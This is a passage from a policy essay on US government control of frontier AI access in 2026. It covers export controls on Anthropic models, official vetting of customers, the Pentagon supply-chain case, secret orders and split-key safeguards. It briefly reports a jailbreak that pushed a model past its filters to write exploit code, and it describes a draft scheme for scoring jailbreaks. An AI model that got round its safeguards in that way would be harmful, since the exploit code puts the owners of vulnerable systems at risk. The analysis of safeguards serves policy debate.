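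The chief executive in order (c) is the person these arrangements should constrain most. An evaluator could find the search in the logs, and a trust or foundation could then replace directors until the board dismissed the chief executive. Today, each of these steps could fail. The evaluators mostly look for other problems and work under agreements that the company can end, Anthropic's trust may lack the deciding seat on the board, and OpenAI's staff once reversed a dismissal within a week. The chief executive would run a real risk of exposure but could still get the search done. An outside institution that held one of the necessary keys could prevent the search.

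A government that gives order (d) can dismiss its own watchdogs, choose among several suppliers and ignore a voluntary accord. It has less control over state prosecutors, judges with secure posts and allied governments. The prosecutors and judges would normally act after the search. An ally with a binding vote could refuse beforehand, but no joint project exists, and a government that already has its own copy of the model wouldn't need to ask.

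## Government orders to developers

A government without its own copy of a powerful AI tool has to go through a developer. It can demand that the developer deny the tool to some users, let officials choose the approved users, supply the tool on the government's terms, or secretly hand over records or access. These demands rest on different legal instruments, and an independent judge is much more likely to examine some demands than others.

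| Demand | US legal instrument | Who can review it | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny access to some users | Export controls | The agency itself; courts on narrow grounds | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Choose the approved users | None; an official request | Probably nobody, because there is no order to challenge | GPT‑5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
| Supply the tool on the state's terms | Procurement law, perhaps the Defense Production Act | Federal courts | Anthropic and the Pentagon, from February 2026 |
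| Hand over records or access in secret | Warrants and surveillance orders that forbid disclosure | A judge, often in a closed hearing | Lavabit, 2013 |

Order (d), to search the opposition party's server, is a demand for use of the model. Officials could also bar the party's security firm from using the model, or secretly obtain the firm's records, which may list unfixed flaws in the server.

### Eighteen days of export controls

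Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. On Friday, 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

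The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which would mean that the technique gave attackers no new capability.

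Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders couldn't check the government's side either. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and almost everything known about it was second-hand. One single-source report suggested that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

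The order's legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, as Dasgupta notes in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026). Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

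Hoefer thinks the rules fit such a model awkwardly because they were written for the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file. A customer of Fable 5 receives only answers, so a developer could argue that nothing is exported. The Commerce Department long made the same argument about rented computing power.

No court appears to have considered that argument. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so challengers are left mainly with constitutional claims and appeals to the department itself. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

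On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved set of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Congress had passed no law requiring such approval.

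Besides a repaired filter, the government obtained commitments from Anthropic. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of Fable, Mythos and future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

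Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government testing. Much of this is sensible, and some of it continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain while its two best models were switched off, and the government never had to show a judge its evidence for the shutdown.

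The new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

### Officials and the customer list

On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 Sol but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the release at the government's request and told the government who was taking part. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). That would mean the government could refuse a customer access, rather than only know who had it.

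OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders who needed them. Reuters quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

No law required OpenAI to comply with the request. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government advanced models before release. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were still under export controls, so it had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

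A request is also harder to challenge than an order. A court can't easily overturn an arrangement that the developer says it accepted. A customer who is denied access may never learn why, or whether officials or the developer made the decision.

On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a platform created under the same executive order. According to MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says*, its official purpose is to collect software flaws from many industries, decide which are most urgent and send repair information to defenders. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped set it up.

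Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reposted by ChinaTechNews, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

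Both accounts could be true, because officials can tell a developer which customers they would object to without having a formal approval procedure. The official description of Gold Eagle covers sharing information about flaws but not choosing a model's users, so it doesn't settle the question.

The rules for joining the government's "trusted partner" programme have remained unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

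The Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which tests models for the government, was known as CAISI until the administration added "superintelligence" to its name. Two former officials said that the White House had also asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others hope that the change will bring it more money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

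The centre's independence matters because its findings can be inconvenient for the government. In June, according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards on Fable 5 were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. The government had just used a flaw in those safeguards to justify a ban. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems operate.

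By December 2026, developers had largely regained control over general access. Anthropic sells a successor, Fable 5.2, to individuals and businesses, and the US government helps review applications only for its highest cyber tier. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for implementing it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and will aim to have board committees review compliance by the end of January. None of the reported milestones limits how officials may influence a developer's choice of customers.

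### The Pentagon's terms

The dispute over how the government itself may use a model began earlier. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

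The talks failed in February 2026. Dario Amodei said officials had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the limits. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders. Nobody has tested in court whether the act could make a developer retrain a model or give up a contract term. The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so Anthropic could have argued that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The government would presumably have replied that it was ordering the same model with fewer conditions.

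The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designations barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on one of the statutes. She found the designation both unlawful and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". ABC News quotes her in a report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

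On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority did not dispute Lin's findings or accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. It held that the question under this statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The central finding, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks that the contract allowed.

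The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government customers, after deployment. But the majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

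Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

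If the ruling stands, it will discourage some safeguards against abuse. The Pentagon could call a model a supply chain risk because it refuses certain tasks, or because it can't run without an outside keyholder's approval. The majority's concern is reasonable in some situations, since an army can't rely on a missile defence system that its supplier might switch off. But the same reasoning would apply to a model that refused to break into an opposition party's server.

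Neither of Anthropic's two limits would clearly have prohibited that break-in. Reading one party's mail isn't mass surveillance, and no weapon is involved. The Pentagon's preferred wording would exclude it in principle because the break-in is a crime, but that offers little protection if the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful and the developer can't see how the model is used.

Anthropic's refusal held. The Pentagon began to remove Claude from its systems, and nobody forced the company to supply it without limits. But a developer's refusal does not bind its competitors. In February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work, which Altman said included limits on the same two uses.

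### Orders that a developer may not mention

Anthropic was able to publish a statement about the June order the same evening, but many orders for records don't allow this. With a national security letter, for example, the FBI can demand a customer's name and address from a communications company without a judge's approval, and can forbid the company to tell anyone. Whether an AI developer counts as a communications company is unsettled. Investigators normally need a court order to get the content of messages, but the court can keep that order sealed.

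A secret order aimed at one user can expose the traffic of everyone on a service. In 2013, the FBI wanted to monitor one user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas (the user was Edward Snowden, as an error in a court filing later revealed). It obtained an order for the key that protected the traffic of all roughly 400,000 users, and the owner, Ladar Levison, could not legally tell them. He first handed over the key printed in tiny type on eleven pages. After the court fined him $5,000 a day, he supplied a usable copy and shut the company down.

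A judge reviewed the demand, so the government was acting under legal limits. But the users could not object because they didn't know about it. Yahoo had fought a surveillance order in a secret court in 2007 and 2008, lost its appeal, and could not publish most of the record until 2014.

An AI developer's records of conversations can be as dangerous as the tool. If an opposition party's security firm has used a model to look for flaws in the party's mail server, officials who obtained those conversations could learn where the server is weak without running their own search. Keeping the records in the firm's own cloud account, as Anthropic now allows, would make them harder to obtain, but the cloud provider could receive the same kind of secret order.

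### A list and a switch

A developer that restricts access well creates a list of verified users and the ability to cut any of them off, and anyone who takes control of the developer can use both. The list may contain the names, employers and identity documents of people who can use the most capable hacking models, along with the work they say they do. Without the list, a government that wanted to know who could defend its opponents would need months to find out.

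In June, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so complying with the order meant withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone, including American companies with influence in Washington. The disruption was large and public, and it lasted eighteen days. If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality, it could have cut off only foreign users within minutes, and far fewer people who could vote or had lobbyists would have complained.

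The same applies to smaller groups. Suppose a developer has 5,000 approved organizations, and three of them protect the opposition's computers. An order to close the whole programme would upset all 5,000, while an order to suspend only those three would affect 0.06% of customers. Each of the three could easily mistake its suspension for an ordinary safety decision. A captor could also have the developer approve a friendly front company.

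A government can't order a developer to cut off access to an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded, which is an argument for publishing models that are not too dangerous. For the most dangerous models, a better answer is to make the developer's customer records less useful to a government and make it harder to cut off a customer's access secretly. A developer can delete passport scans once it has checked them, or have an independent body hold customers' identities and release them one at a time under a court order. Both options make it somewhat harder to trace a thief or a dishonest tester.

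The switch is harder to design. If any authorized employee can suspend a customer without approval, someone who wants to misuse the switch needs to control only one employee. The developer could let a suspension take effect immediately but lapse after 48 hours unless a reviewer outside the company confirms it. It could also give the customer a written reason. An official who wanted to take the tool away from the opposition's defenders would then have to persuade the reviewer within 48 hours or keep inventing new suspicions to justify further suspensions.

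### Elected officials or company executives

One argument for leaving these decisions to an elected government is that nobody voted for Amodei or Altman, who both run companies that earn money from the models they judge safe. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Officials may also know about threats that they can't discuss with a company. A Trump-aligned think tank that supports the Pentagon in court cites Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. If the technology is that dangerous, the argument goes, it is strange to leave the final decision to a private firm.

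This is a strong argument against control by companies, but a weaker one for control by whichever officials are in office. Legislators are elected too, and they usually decide such matters by law. In June, the public could not vote on the criteria for a ban because nobody had published any. Hoefer contrasts ordinary rulemaking, in which affected people can comment on a draft, with a series of individual decisions that gradually comes to work like a rule without being adopted as one.

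Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and doesn't claim a right to decide alone. Other supporters of the company's lawsuit see no conflict with national security. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials joined Catholic theologians in asking for a rehearing. They claimed in their filings that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

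Published criteria are possible, at least for judging whether a safeguard has failed. After the June order, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began to draft a way of scoring jailbreaks (techniques that get past a model's safeguards). It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
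- How easily can somebody find the technique?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, because eight other models could already do the same. A government that still wanted to ban Fable 5 would have to explain why. However, someone other than the developer would have to assign the score, and it would not show which customers deserve access. The law would need separate criteria for that, such as competence and security, and should expressly exclude political affiliation.

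US surveillance law suggests an answer to the best objection to a statute, which is that it is too slow for an emergency. The attorney general can authorize urgent surveillance immediately but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI could let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once if it gave written reasons, but require a judge's approval to continue the suspension beyond a week. Under that rule, the June order would have needed a judge's approval by 19 June. Instead, it lasted eleven days past that date and ended when the department was satisfied.

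Judges can hear secret evidence in a closed courtroom, so confidentiality isn't a reason to exclude them. A greater concern is that they tend to defer to the government on national security, as the Washington court did. They are also slow, and that court ruled more than six months after the designation. A ruling that late is useful to a company that hopes to recover its customers, but much less useful to a party whose mail somebody could steal in an afternoon.

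The case for a statute is still stronger when the government wants to deny access or choose users. A statute keeps elected officials in charge of the policy and makes it harder for them to use that policy against their opponents. It also protects other companies from a developer that wants to keep rivals from using its model. But it depends on courts and a legislature that are willing to enforce it, and a leader who has filled both with loyalists can write the criteria to suit himself.

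### Foreign keyholders, disclosure and shared control

Placing keyholders in several countries could stop one government from obtaining every approval. The keyholders have to be independent, because US law requires a company to produce data it controls even if it stores the data abroad. An Irish subsidiary of an American developer therefore offers little protection, while an Irish university that no American company controls offers more.

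SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, used to keep copies of European messages in a US data centre, where the Treasury obtained them by subpoena after the attacks of September 2001. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and by the end of 2009 SWIFT had stopped storing those messages in the United States. The Treasury then needed an agreement with the European Union to obtain them. Since 2010, that agreement has required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request.

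The move gave Europol a say over the requests. Europol approved all of the first ones, but its data-protection supervisors later found them too vague to check properly. A foreign keyholder needs enough information to judge a request, and its government may value good relations with the US government more than the privacy of an American opposition party.

The US government could also prevent such a scheme from starting. The June order barred foreigners from using two models, and a similar order could bar a developer from giving foreigners shares of a model's key. A developer that wants keyholders abroad would be wise to appoint them before a dispute begins, ideally with the support of Congress.

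Disclosure takes less effort. Anthropic's statement of 12 June let customers, reporters and other companies question the order within hours. This may have shortened the time the order was in force, although the company's new filter and promises probably mattered more. Developers could commit to publishing every order they may lawfully publish and to telling affected customers.

Secret orders are the obvious gap. US law lets a company publish the number of national security orders it receives only in broad bands, the narrowest of which is 0 to 99, so a company that received one abusive order would report the same band as one that received none. A better rule would let the developer give outside witnesses a fingerprint of each order and require a court to unseal the order after a few years, unless the government showed that the order must stay secret. This would make abuse riskier for officials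 who expect to lose power one day, but it would not prevent a search.

The third defence is to build a system that the developer cannot unlock alone. Apple lacked this defence in 2016, when a US magistrate ordered it to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple could have complied alone, because an iPhone accepts any software with Apple's signature. It refused, and the FBI dropped the case after somebody else found a way in, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

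If the iPhone had required an independent body's signature as well as Apple's, an order to Apple alone would not have been enough. Similarly, if a model's weights stay encrypted until several keyholders approve, the developer can truthfully tell an official that it cannot decrypt them on its own.

A government can respond by ordering the developer to change the design. In early 2025, the British government reportedly gave Apple a secret order to provide access to encrypted backups that Apple itself could not read. Apple stopped offering this encryption to new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to give it up. A government could likewise tell a developer to deliver its next model without split keys, or it could buy from a competitor that never used them.

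Shared control also does not protect against an order to deny access. A single data-centre operator can switch the model off, even if running it requires three keyholders. No technical arrangement can make a company provide a service that the law forbids, so protection against such an order has to come from the courts.

### Order (d) when officials can punish a refusal

No instrument in the table authorizes a break-in at an opposition party. A developer that received such an order could refuse, sue and, unless a court had sealed the matter, tell the public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is some evidence that resisting an order can work. The company kept its limits, won in one court and continued to sell its models.

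A government with no lawful way to compel the search can still pressure the developer if it has lawful ways to punish a refusal. It could cite a flaw in the developer's safeguards and impose export controls, or label the company a supply chain risk. A court might accept the official reason for either step. The chief executive would have to decide whether to put the company's main product at risk by refusing a single search that might never become known.

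Some chief executives would refuse, and the government could then take the order to another supplier. It would not have to ask a company if it already ran a capable model on its own network. Publicity, a lawsuit or an honest official might still stop the search, but the tool itself has none of these safeguards built in.

As of December 2026, a determined US government could therefore probably carry out order (d). The safeguard most likely to stop it is a model that can run only with the consent of keyholders the government doesn't control, provided the government has no other copy. No developer is known to have built this safeguard.
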